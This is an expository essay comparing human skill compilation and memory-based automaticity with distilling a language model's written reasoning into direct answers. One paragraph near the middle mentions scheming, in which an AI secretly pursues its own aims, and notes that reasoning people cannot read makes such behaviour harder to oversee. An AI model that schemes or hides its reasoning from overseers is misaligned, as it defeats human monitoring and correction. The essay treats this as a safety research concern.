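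When the program fails to recall "broke", the new rule produces "breaked". The program still gives recall a higher estimate than the rule, because irregular forms have certain advantages over regular ones. The error becomes rarer as the memory of "broke" grows stronger. Children similarly use irregular verbs correctly at first, then make errors of this kind, and later recover. The program recovers without anyone correcting it, which matters because parents seldom correct such errors.

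### What changes with practice

Anderson recorded a student using the side-angle-side postulate, which says that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first exercise that needed it, the student reread the postulate aloud and fitted it to the diagram one part at a time, with long pauses. After four more exercises, he named it "right off the top of my head". He was faster, no longer rehearsed the wording, and seemed to match the postulate in a single step. But he was only one student, and he called his answer a guess, which had a good chance of being right because the exercises followed a section on just two postulates.

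Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, reports larger studies of students learning the programming language LISP. The students first wrote a function that returns the first item of a list, then one that returns the second. The median number of errors in laying out the definition fell from two to zero, and the median time fell from 237 seconds to 96. ACT could explain so large an improvement after one problem, because the theory at the time allowed people to compile a rule from a single solution. But the students might have remembered their first function and copied its layout.

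An experiment by Anderson and McKendree largely rules out this kind of copying. People practised working out the results of pairs of LISP functions, and some pairs came up three times as often as others. The pairs that were frequent for one group were rare for the other, but both groups saw each function equally often. Over four days, people averaged 6.55 seconds on frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds on rare ones. They applied each pair to new data every time, so they couldn't remember the answers. The advantage had to come from practice with the combination, as composition predicts.

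In an experiment with Singley, people edited text while trying to remember facts they heard. At first they had particular trouble with facts about an imaginary text editor, but their memory for these improved as they practised editing. Their memory for unrelated facts started out better and did not improve. This fits proceduralization, because beginners have to hold facts about the editor they are using in working memory, where those facts interfere with similar ones, and practised people no longer have to.

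### A model that learns air traffic control

Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on a more complex task, a simulation in which the player lands planes before their fuel runs out. Wind and runway conditions determine which planes can land where. The program started with the instructions stored as facts and with general rules for looking at the screen, pressing keys and switching goals, but no rules specific to air traffic control. At first, to look for a plane to land, it had to retrieve an instruction, retrieve the location of the relevant part of the screen, and move its simulated gaze there. Compilation reduced this to one rule: "if you have to land a plane, look at the bottom left of the screen".

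Taatgen and Lee compared the program with 65 college students over ten sessions of ten minutes. The number of planes landed rose in much the same way for both, with r² = 0.97, where 1 would mean one curve predicts the other perfectly. Taatgen and Lee left ACT-R's settings at their default values rather than adjusting them to obtain this fit. The program started ahead of the students, probably because its instructions already contained screen locations and a fairly efficient strategy that the students had to discover.

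r² can also be high when the program is consistently slower or faster than the students. It was 0.91 for bringing planes in from the queue, although the program was slower than the students in every session but the first. Performance in many skills improves quickly at first and then levels off, so other theories of learning might fit the overall curve too.

Differences between people provide a test that depends less on the shape of the curve. Ackerman found that general intelligence predicted early performance on the task, while speed of movement mattered more later. Taatgen reproduced this pattern in an earlier program by varying its working memory and the time it took to press a key. Working memory mattered most while the program was still retrieving instructions. Once it had compiled them, key-press speed accounted for more of the remaining variation. However, the program performed much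 worse than people, with a best score of around 2,000 points compared with their 3,500.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a rival to ACT-R, learns rules when it gets stuck. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes chunking as a mechanism that acquires rules from experience with goals. If no rule applies, or if Soar can't choose between several, it reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Once the impasse is resolved, Soar stores a new rule, called a chunk, that summarises the work. For C + 2, it might reach an impasse, count to E within the subgoal, and store a rule that gives E directly. The next time, the rule applies before an impasse can arise. This kind of chunk is quite different from the group of pieces a chess player remembers.

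*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that ACT-R merges two successive rules at a time and has to learn a new rule several times before using it. Soar can compile an entire subgoal, however many rules it involved, and needs to learn the result only once. Soar's method is efficient but doesn't seem to match how people learn, so to model human learning closely, researchers have had to modify Soar to learn a rule several times before using it.

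One of chunking's two well-known problems is that it sometimes produces rules that are too general, as Taatgen and Lee report. The condition of such a rule leaves out something the answer depended on. Suppose an exercise tells the learner to skip vowels, so that C + 2 is F. If the new rule's condition doesn't mention skipping vowels, the rule will also produce F in ordinary alphabet arithmetic, where the correct answer is E.

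Second, a learned rule can take more time than it saves. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* traces the delay to testing whether the rule applies to the current situation. If a rule has five conditions and each could match ten items in working memory, there are up to 100,000 combinations to check. In extreme cases, Soar may get slower as it learns. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) describe one cause. Soar uses knowledge about which options to try when it solves the original problem. If matching the new rule doesn't use that knowledge, it may search through options that the original solution avoided.

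One remedy, according to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), is to delete chunks that the program seldom uses. ACT-R limits the problem by keeping its rules small. A neural network of fixed size doesn't have this problem, because training doesn't make a forward pass longer. Overly general rules are a more relevant warning for distillation, because a student model can learn an answer without learning when it applies.

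### If distillation works like compilation

If distillation resembles compilation, a distilled model should inherit the mistakes in the reasoning it learned from. Suppose the alphabet learner mistakenly believes that F follows D. She counts from C to F and compiles the rule that C + 2 is F. If a friend then corrects her, she will count correctly but still answer F when she uses the compiled rule. Anderson says that a faulty procedure is much harder to correct than a faulty fact. Researchers could test this in a language model by distilling its reasoning, correcting one of the facts behind it, and asking the question again without allowing any reasoning. If the analogy holds, the model will often give the old answer.

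Correct reasoning can also become a bad habit. In experiments by Luchins, people who had solved a series of geometry problems by proving two triangles congruent then used the same method on a problem with a much simpler proof. In ACT, practice merges the steps of the longer method into one strong rule, which can then take precedence over the rule for the simpler proof. Anderson notes that about half a dozen problems can produce this effect.

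Compilation can also remove checks. A person following instructions that include pulling a lever can stop to consider whether pulling it is safe. Once she has compiled the procedure, she may pull the lever as part of a fixed sequence, without considering this. Anderson thinks human compilation is gradual partly because this gives the learner time to notice a missing check while she is still monitoring some of what she does. Training a model on final answers alone removes the written checks from every example at once. Shortening the reasoning in stages would be closer to the human process.

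A compiled response also contains no reasons. The rule for C + 2 doesn't include D, so a person who uses it has to count again to explain her answer. Similarly, a distilled model that explains a direct answer would produce new reasoning, which might differ from whatever led to the answer.

In one respect, human compilation should be more faithful to the original reasoning than answer-only distillation, because ACT-R builds a new rule from the steps it has just carried out, while answer-only distillation discards them. Anderson warns that students who copy answers will compile only a procedure for copying, and he recommends telling them they have made an error without giving them the answer. A network can't copy an answer that isn't in the question, but it too may match the answers without learning to count.

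## Can a language model absorb reasoning it first had to write out?

Anderson's geometry student at first read the postulate aloud and later just named it. Researchers have tried two main ways to move a language model through a similar change, from writing out its reasoning to answering directly. One method discards all the reasoning at once and trains the model on final answers, while the other deletes the reasoning a few tokens at a time as training continues. Gradual deletion has produced more striking results, but on narrow tasks and with far more training data.

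### Training on the answers alone

Yu and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model that is weak by today's standards. They had the model answer questions by a slow method, then trained it on its own final answers without the reasoning. They dropped any question on which the model's repeated attempts didn't agree well enough.

"Distilling System 2 into System 1" tested four slow methods. In "rephrase and respond", the model rewrites the question more fully before answering. In "System 2 attention", it rewrites the question to remove irrelevant or biased material. In "branch-solve-merge", used to judge which of two replies is better, it lists criteria, scores the replies on each one separately and combines the scores. The fourth method was ordinary chain of thought.

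| Task | Slow method | Direct answers before training | Slow method's answers | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase and respond | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase and respond | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a biased hint | System 2 attention | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | Branch-solve-merge | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
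| Grade-school mathematics | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The judging task was the clearest success. The slow method used about 2,118 tokens per verdict and the student used four, yet the student agreed with human judges more often. It was also more consistent, changing its verdict in 12.2% of cases when the order of the two replies was swapped, compared with 30.4% for the slow method. The student also outperformed the slow method on a second set of questions from a different source.

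The coin-flip student came within two points of its teacher, but its replies still averaged about 50 tokens, which is long for a yes-or-no question. It may have been working out part of the answer in the reply. The training had removed the rephrasing stage, but not necessarily all of the written reasoning.

The method failed in mathematics, where the student did no better than the original model had when it answered directly after seeing eight sample questions with answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. The training data was probably also a problem, since it had only 7,461 questions and about 43% of the answers were wrong.

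### Compiling a method or learning the task?

In the last-letter task, a model gives the last letter of each word, so the answer for "Edgar Bob" is "rb". The student's 98.0% is impressive, but odd if the student compiled its teacher's method. A compiled procedure should give the same answers as the original, and the teacher was wrong more than half the time.

Yu and colleagues also trained a control on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way. It scored 69.5%, so training produced 39.5 of the 68 points of improvement without any slow method to compile. The control had probably learned what the question asked for and what an answer should look like.

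The remaining 28.5 points did depend on the slow method, but perhaps only because it supplied more correct examples. Without the agreement filter, the student still reached 87.5%, although many of its training answers must have been wrong. A student can learn the rule from such examples because the correct answers all follow it, while the errors can vary in many ways. A useful further control would train the model on the same questions with answers from an answer key. If it also scored about 98%, the rephrasing would have mattered only as a source of answers.

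The coin-flip control gained nothing and scored 54.5%. But the model's direct answers were close to guesswork and gave the control little to learn from, so its failure doesn't show that the successful student compiled a method. The untrained model's score rose from 56.1% to 66.8% when the original question also included "Flip means reverse" and asked for a yes or no. That gain is about half the slow method's, so much of the model's difficulty was apparently in understanding the question.

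These experiments show that a model can get better at answering directly by training on answers it reached through written reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that the model learned to carry out the same reasoning internally. Testing for that requires a task where the model clearly understands the question but still can't answer it without writing out intermediate steps.

### Deleting the reasoning a little at a time

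In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first train a model to write out the working for long multiplication, then shorten the working in stages. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model writes each number's digits in reverse order, which makes them easier to predict, so at first it learns to write 84 + 063, followed by 804. The researchers then delete the first token of the working, so the model has to start from 4 + 063. After six deletions no working remains, and the model has to produce 804 immediately.

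Write x for the question, z_1, …, z_m for the tokens of working and y for the answer. After s deletions, training minimises

−log P_θ(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

Once s reaches m, the loss is −log P_θ(y | x), the usual objective for training on answers alone. Gradual deletion and answer-only training therefore end with the same objective, but the model starts the final stage from different weights.

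Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which at first made training unstable. To fix this, Deng and colleagues deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, giving the model some early practice at the next stage. They also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. Dropping either measure made training worse, as did deleting tokens twice as fast or starting from the end of the working.

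With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million weights, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The full working takes 246 tokens, so answering directly was 11 times faster. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none of the nine-digit problems right, and only 29% of those with four-digit numbers. This comparison is much better evidence of internalization than the last-letter task, because the answer-only model had the same number of problems to learn from (808,000), with correct answers to all of them, and lacked only the working.

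An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), moved the reasoning inside the network more literally. It replaced "horizontal" reasoning, written one word after another, with "vertical" reasoning, which passes from layer to layer. The researchers recorded a teacher network's internal values as it wrote out its working, then trained a second network to predict some of them from the question alone. The second network's first layer predicted values from early in the working, and its last layer predicted values from the end. A student network used these predictions to answer. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 2% to 96%, but GPT-2 Small reached only 10%, compared with 95% after gradual deletion.

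Some of the steps seem to remain inside a network trained by gradual deletion. *Why Can’t Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares such a network with one that received standard training and failed to learn multiplication. The University of Chicago reports that the researchers could read running sums from the successful network's internal values but not from the other network's. The successful network's early layers multiply pairs of digits and store the products, and later layers retrieve the ones needed for each digit of the answer. By contrast, the compiled rule for C + 2 in the previous section goes straight to E without passing through D.

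Word problems proved harder to internalize. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems on which Yu and colleagues' method failed, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written working, 51% after gradual deletion and 38% after training on answers alone. Phi-3, a smaller model, gained almost nothing from gradual deletion. It scored 74% with written working, 31% after gradual deletion and 28% after training on answers alone.

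Mistral 7B's 38% also helps to explain Yu and colleagues' failure. Mistral 7B is a tenth of the size of their model and was also trained on answers alone, but it learned from about 378,000 problems instead of 7,461. So their 7.1% doesn't show that a model can't answer such problems directly. Their small and error-ridden training set is at least part of the reason for the low score.

### Counting without writing the count

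Tsilivis and colleagues chose a simpler task so that they could vary the number of steps and the difficulty of each step separately. A semiautomaton is a device that is always in one of several states and moves to another state with each input. Most of their experiments use counters that work like a dial with n positions. If q_t is the position after t inputs and σ_{t+1} is the next input, then

q_{t+1} = (q_t + σ_{t+1}) mod n.

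A dial with five positions starts at 0 and advances by each input in turn, so the inputs 3, 4 and 1 move it to 3, then 2, then 3. The network sees all the inputs and has to give the final position. Another task uses a device that rearranges three objects, where the order of the inputs matters.

They compared three ways of training a transformer. End-to-end training uses only the inputs and the final state. Chain-of-thought training also uses every intermediate state. The third method starts with chain-of-thought training and then removes the intermediate states in stages, as Deng and colleagues did with written reasoning steps.

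The main comparison used four-layer networks and sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs, with 30 networks trained for each combination of device and length. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on new sequences exceeded 95%. End-to-end training failed. Chain-of-thought training succeeded, but the network had to write out every state. Gradually removing the written states often produced a network that gave the final state directly, and runs tended either to succeed or to stay near chance.

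The order of removal mattered. For dials with three, five and seven positions, removing the earliest states first succeeded in about a third of runs, while removing the latest first never succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because the network has to learn where in the text to jump over the removed states. The jump always comes directly after the question when the earliest states are removed first, but otherwise its position changes at every stage.

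A network can also learn without a fixed schedule, from a random mixture of short and long chains, if each question comes with a token giving the required answer length. The same network can then answer directly or write out every state on request. Gradual shortening is closer to human practice, but at least for counters, training on the intermediate lengths at some point seems to be enough.

### Why a wide network did better than a deep one

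A network that internalized 25 steps by giving each step its own layer would need about 25 layers. But some calculations can be regrouped to take fewer rounds. For example, you can add 25 numbers in five rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Earlier theoretical work showed that transformers can simulate any semiautomaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

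Tsilivis and colleagues tested how well networks with 4, 10 or 25 layers internalized 25 steps on a seven-position dial. The networks had about the same total number of weights, so the shallower ones were wider, meaning each layer held more values for each token. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often. The 25-layer networks did poorly, even though they had room for one step per layer. On some counters, a single layer was enough.

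This counts against the idea that the network's layers carry out the written steps one after another. The networks probably found a way to do much of the counting in parallel, but the experiment shows only which networks learn the task and doesn't directly reveal how they do it.

Success rates also dropped when the number of positions on a dial was prime, so dials with 11 and 13 positions were harder to internalize than those with 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can split some counts into smaller ones. A position on a 12-position dial is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4, so a network can track two small dials instead of a large one. They prove that a network width proportional to the sum of such factors is enough, and this sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for a dial with 12 positions but 11 for one with 11. They conjecture that a more compact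 solution takes fewer examples to learn. But 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split this way, so the theorem doesn't explain why that dial was easier than the one with 13 positions.

### What the fast network loses

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences that followed the same counting rule but had more large numbers than in training. Networks that wrote out every state did nearly as well as before, but internalized networks were much less likely to pass, and many that had been perfect on ordinary sequences failed.

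A network that writes out its states adds only two small numbers at a time, while an internalized network has to deal with many at once. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it can't learn to do this reliably from ordinary sequences. On a three-position dial with 25 inputs, the inputs add up to about 25 on average in training but about 40 in the test. If the network has learned which totals go with which positions, it will have had few examples near 40 to learn from.

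By their strict definition, which requires the fast network to match the slow procedure on every input, these networks have not internalized counting. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore also give a looser definition. Let D be a distribution of questions x with correct answers y, and let ℓ measure the error of an answer. The fast network h_θ′ then internalizes the slow procedure P(h_θ) on D, to within ε, if it is faster and

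|E_D[ℓ(h_θ′(x), y)] − E_D[ℓ(P(h_θ)(x), y)]| ≤ ε.

This looser version compares only average errors, so the two could fail on entirely different questions and still satisfy it. It also doesn't cover questions outside D. Most experiments on internalization, including those on multiplication, test only something like this version.

The network trained on a mixture of lengths did better on the unusual sequences when asked to write out the full chain. A network trained by gradual removal did not have this partial remedy. The mixed-length network resembles the alphabet learner in the previous section, who can go back to counting when she has no compiled rule for a sum.

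### What the parity theorem proves

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization works in one case, where the input is a string of d bits and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain hidden positions are 1. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, a learner that has found 2 and 5 but not 7 is still right only half the time, so its partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. This makes the problem very hard to learn from answers alone when there are many hidden positions.

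The written chain solves this by revealing the positions one by one. Its first token is the bit in position 2, its second is the parity of positions 2 and 5, and its third is the full answer. Under the theorem, with high probability, a network trained on the chain first learns to write it correctly. When training then removes the tokens from the left, the network learns to give the correct answer directly for all 2^d possible inputs. This takes time polynomial in d.

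The proof follows the weights through each stage. After stage t, the network gives a weight of −1 to the first t hidden positions and 0 to all others. Each stage therefore has to find only one more position. At the end, with hidden positions i_1, …, i_k, the network computes

f(x) = σ(−x_{i_1} − … − x_{i_k}),

where σ gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.

This network is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one layer, and its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, depends only on where a bit is, not on its value. The researchers round the weights to whole numbers after each stage, though an experiment with 20 bits, nine of them hidden, worked without rounding. Most importantly, they build σ into the network and keep it fixed, so the network has to learn which bits to count but not how to tell odd from even.

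Tsilivis and colleagues think this last simplification is the main reason the theorem guarantees perfect answers on every sequence while their real networks failed on unusual ones. They call their analysis the first of its kind, but *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* also proves that gradually removing the written steps can keep the advantage of explicit reasoning. For parity, that advantage is a reduction in the number of training examples needed from exponential to polynomial.

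The proof supports the comparison with human instruction in one important way. Weights that gave the network the fast solution existed, but training on answers alone could not be expected to find them. Writing out the steps made it possible for training to find those weights, and the network no longer needed the steps afterwards.

### Why some procedures don't fit into one pass

Sometimes no set of weights would let the model do the reasoning in a single pass. A transformer can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but an operation that depends on the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations a pass can do in sequence, however long the question is. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit because each new token comes from another pass that can use the tokens before it.

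*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems whose chain of dependent steps has to grow with the size of the input. One example is graph connectivity, such as working out whether you can get from one station to another on a railway map. A given network might manage every map up to some size, but no amount of distillation would let it answer for maps of every size without writing out the steps.

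The length of the written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether this limit applies. A model can do a counter's 25 written steps in very few layers because the additions can be regrouped, but it can't shorten a chain this way if each step really needs the result of the one before.

Networks can also fail to absorb reasoning for practical reasons. GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the working for multiplying two 11-digit numbers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. When the researchers stopped the deletions partway, the model wrote only part of the working, answered over 70% of the problems correctly and was four times as fast as with the full working.

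Absorbing a procedure also takes up room in the weights. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7 × 26. A model that can write out its working only needs to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add, so it can solve 7 × 26 even if it was trained only on these simpler problems. A model that answers directly must also learn the results for two-digit numbers, and the amount it must store grows quadratically with the number of digits.

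Writing out reasoning can also introduce errors, because a mistake in one step can throw off the steps after it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the added error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier errors. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. A student that answers directly avoids this buildup of errors, which is one way it could outperform its teacher.

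### What models answer without writing anything

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, got 45% right on a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Putting meaningless text, such as a string of numbers, between the question and the answer raised the score to 51%. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, though it contains no reasoning and adds no layers. Tests on models released before 2024 had found no such benefit.

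Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures this ability because it regards reasoning that people can't read as a risk factor for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. It converts scores into a time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that a model gets right half the time. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical entrant in AIME, an American maths competition, would take, so errors in those estimates also affect the horizon.

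Neither measurement shows where the ability came from. A model that answers a competition problem immediately may have absorbed written solutions, or it may have learned from many problems and answers without internalizing any particular procedure. Researchers can distinguish these explanations in experiments like those on multiplication, because they control whether the model ever sees the intermediate steps.

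Developers who distil chain of thought often keep it. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work typically trained a smaller student to imitate a larger model's written thoughts, which is trace distillation. Each token then takes less compute to produce, and the student can still use as many passes as the problem requires. Another line of research keeps the intermediate steps but replaces the words with internal vectors. In this line, *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains the model on each step separately, because training on the final answer alone tends to be less stable. In both cases the model still takes intermediate steps before it answers, so neither approach makes the response automatic in the way gradual deletion does.

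## Does practice speed up the rule or replace it with remembered answers?

Someone who has practised alphabet arithmetic says "E" as soon as she sees C + 2. According to ACT-R, practice has compiled her counting into a rule that gives E directly. But she may instead remember that the answer was E last time, in which case she has stopped counting without getting any faster at it. Both explanations fit her answer to C + 2, but they can predict different results on a problem she has never practised. A distilled model may likewise have learned a procedure or a large stock of answers.

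### A race between counting and remembering

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, makes the case for memory. His theory assumes that paying attention to a problem stores a memory of it and also calls up any earlier memories of it. Each encounter leaves a separate memory, or instance, so after ten attempts at C + 2 the learner has ten memories of it rather than a single strong one. Retrieval starts at the same time as the algorithm, Logan's term for counting or any other general method. The learner gives whichever answer comes first. If the algorithm takes time A and the i-th memory takes time R_i to retrieve, the response time after n encounters is

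T_n = min(A, R_1, R_2, …, R_n).

Counting takes as long as it did before practice, and the average time to retrieve any one memory also stays the same. The learner gets faster only because having more memories makes it more likely that one of them will come back unusually quickly.

To work out how much faster, Logan supposes that retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, which can resemble the lopsided spread of real reaction times. The chance that a memory takes longer than t to retrieve is then

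P(R > t) = exp[−(t/a)^c],

where a sets the scale and c the shape. The fastest of n memories takes longer than t only if all n do. If the retrievals are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

P(fastest > t) = exp[−n(t/a)^c] = exp[−(t / (a·n^(−1/c)))^c].

This is the original distribution with a replaced by a·n^(−1/c), so the average time falls in proportion to n^(−1/c). Suppose c = 2 and a single memory takes two seconds on average. The fastest of four memories then takes one second on average, because 4^(−1/2) is a half. The fastest of 16 takes half a second, so the twelve extra encounters save half as much time as the first three did.

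Psychologists call this pattern the power law of practice. In its usual form, the time after n trials is

T = T_min + B·n^(−k),

where T_min is the shortest possible time, B is the amount the learner can save and k is the rate of learning. Researchers had reported such curves for tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, and by 1988 they expected any theory of skill to produce one. Logan's theory also predicts that the standard deviation, a measure of how much times vary, falls with the same exponent as the average, because the whole distribution shrinks together. No other theory at the time predicted this.

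The derivation leaves out the algorithm, so Logan simulated races that included it. Averaged over all his simulations, the algorithm won only 21% of races after 16 presentations of a problem. The algorithm's speed also mattered less with practice. The gap between average times with a 350-millisecond and a 450-millisecond algorithm shrank from 97 milliseconds at the start to 15 after 32 presentations. The same mechanism could explain why people with enough practice answer C + 5 almost as quickly as C + 2.

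### Practising half the alphabet

In Logan's main test of arithmetic, people judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. Beginners typically take 400–500 milliseconds longer for each letter they have to count. Participants practised with ten letters from one half of the alphabet and the numbers 2 to 5. They saw each of the 80 problems, some of them false, 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, their response times hardly depended on the number added.

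In a thirteenth session, participants worked with letters from the other half of the alphabet. Each count again added about 400 milliseconds. After 5,760 practice trials, they still counted at close to a beginner's rate. This result is hard to explain if practice mainly makes counting more efficient, though it would also fit a theory in which people compile a separate rule for each problem.

The learning curves fitted the theory fairly well for problems that added 2, 3 or 4, but learning suddenly sped up for those that added 5 after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. When Gordon Logan tried the task himself, he used his initials to remember G + 5 = L. This evidence supports a switch to memory, but not the steady accumulation of memories described in the race theory.

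People can reach automaticity without long practice at counting. Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, compared 12 sessions of practice on 40 facts with a single session in which people learned six facts by rote. Both produced the same degree of automaticity. The rate of learning depended on how often each fact appeared, not on how many facts there were. Whether people learned by doing the task or by memorising the facts also made no important difference. So a fast answer isn't evidence that the person ever solved that problem by counting.

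In another experiment, Logan looked for the separate memories. Some participants made the same judgement about each string of letters every time, such as whether it was a word. Others alternated between judging whether it was a word and whether they could pronounce it. Among those who started with the word judgement, participants who alternated benefited less from practice but could estimate how often they had seen each string just as well. They had evidently stored the encounters even when the memories didn't help them respond faster. Logan admits that people could have both separate memories and a single association that strengthens with practice.

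### A switch instead of a race

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees that people move from calculation to memory but thinks they can complete only one retrieval at a time. In his theory, a person chooses one method early in each trial, and practice strengthens a single memory for each problem.

He invented an operation, written #, to test this. To solve 4 # 17, a student subtracts 4 from 17 to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and adds 17 to get 31. Eighteen students practised 12 such problems 90 times each, and on a third of the trials they reported how they had found the answer. By about the sixtieth time they saw a problem, they reported remembering the answer on nearly every trial. The switch was abrupt for 41% of the problems, with a student reporting calculating up to a certain point and only remembering after it.

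Average response times did not follow a power law, though they did within each method. If p_n is the share of trials on which students calculate at exposure n, the overall average is

T(n) = p_n·T_calculate(n) + (1 − p_n)·T_remember(n).

Both times on the right fall along power curves. But as students switch methods, p_n drops from 1 to 0, and for a while the average falls faster than a single power curve would. Another student said he calculated almost the whole time, and his times didn't show this faster drop. He was among the fastest at the start and the slowest of all 19 by the end.

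Rickard's second experiment challenges the race model more directly. Twenty-one students practised alphabet problems with the numbers 3, 5 and 7. They reported remembering the answer on 79.4% of trials with 3s, 79.1% with 5s and 79.9% with 7s. The race model predicts that memory should beat counting sooner on the 7s, because counting seven letters takes longer than counting three. Rickard's own theory predicts similar rates, because memory competes only with the first step of counting, which is equally hard in all three cases.

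This evidence depends on people knowing which method they used. Compton and Logan let people report that they had counted and remembered at the same time. People reported this for 24% of problems, and their times on those problems fell between the times for counting and remembering. Rickard's students could only choose calculation, memory or "other". His results are strong evidence that people switch to memory, but weaker evidence that the two methods never run together.

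### Does averaging create the power law?

Averaging over people can also change the shape of a learning curve. Suppose that in every session one learner cuts the time she could still save by 50%, while another cuts his by 10%. Each improves by the same percentage each time, which gives an exponential curve. If both start with 100 units to save, their average falls to 70, then 53, then about 43. Those are drops of 30%, 24% and 19%. The average's percentage drop shrinks with practice, as it does in a power curve, even though each learner's stays constant.

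Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, checked this with 7,910 learning curves from 475 people. An exponential curve fitted better than a power curve in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law. Rickard reduced this problem by averaging the logarithms of response times, which preserves a power law if each person's data follow one (leaving aside the minimum time) but doesn't show that they do.

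This weakens one of the main arguments for instance theory. It is equally a problem for Rickard's theory and others built to produce power curves. The results from the untrained half of the alphabet are better evidence for memory, because they don't depend on the exact shape of any curve.

### People use rules and examples together

A production rule works in only one direction, so reversing the problem can show whether someone is using a rule or remembering an answer. Someone who remembers that D + 3 = G can also use that fact to answer G − 3, but a rule for adding shouldn't help with subtracting.

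Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) used this difference in *The Role of Examples and Rules*. Students memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They later learned that each fact illustrated a rule for its sport, such as that the second skydiving session was always two days later and one hour earlier. They then saw one of the two times and had to work out the other. For each sport, they practised mostly in one direction, either from the first time to the second or the reverse. They were probably using production rules if they did better in the practised direction even on new examples, and probably remembering answers if they were faster on repeated examples.

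Practice did both. In the second experiment, 22 students practised for five days, with only some examples recurring. On the last day, they were 0.47 seconds faster on recurring examples and 0.32 seconds faster in the practised direction, and average times were between six and seven seconds. The advantage of the practised direction had appeared around the third day. By the end, students couldn't recall 37% of the facts they had originally memorised. Yet they made errors only 3% of the time when they applied the rules, so they can't have been working everything out from the original examples.

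Anderson and colleagues describe four overlapping ways of answering. A student first adapts a memorised example, then puts the rule into words, then acquires a production rule, and finally remembers the answers to problems that recur. Logan's theory focuses on the shift to remembered answers. The experiments suggest that practice can improve a rule and add to the answers a student remembers at the same time.

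In the third experiment, one group practised with only two examples per rule, another always had new examples, and a third had a mixture. On a final test with new examples, the first group averaged 11.2 seconds, compared with 9.6 and 9.0 for the others. Its error rate was also higher, at 10.1% against 4.0% and 4.5%, but error rates varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. A student model trained on a few recurring questions may therefore seem as skilled as one trained on many until both are tested on new questions.

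### Do adults still count when they add 3 and 2?

Children usually learn to add by counting, and the standard view is that adults remember the answers. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that each extra count added about 410 milliseconds to first graders' times on simple sums. For adults the figure was only 20 milliseconds, which seemed much too fast for counting. They suggested that adults usually remember the answer, but count on the 5% or so of trials when they can't. If counting takes 400 milliseconds per step, this would add an average of 20 milliseconds for each extra count.

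Barrouillet and Fayol (1998) supported the standard view in *From algorithmic computing to direct retrieval*. They asked second graders and adults to add or subtract a number from 1 to 4 across a series of numbers or letters, while keeping the results in mind. The size of the number affected the children's performance with both numbers and letters, but it clearly affected the adults only with letters. This suggests that adults remember number facts but have to count through the alphabet.

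Barrouillet later helped make the case for counting. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) gave 90 adults all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9. Among small sums, answer times rose steadily with the size of the numbers only when both were between 1 and 4, and they did so even when people said they had remembered the answer. Times for the other small sums were compatible with memory. Uittenhove and colleagues propose that adults move along a mental number sequence so quickly that they mistake this for remembering. The process might work only up to 4 because people can hold about four items in the focus of attention.

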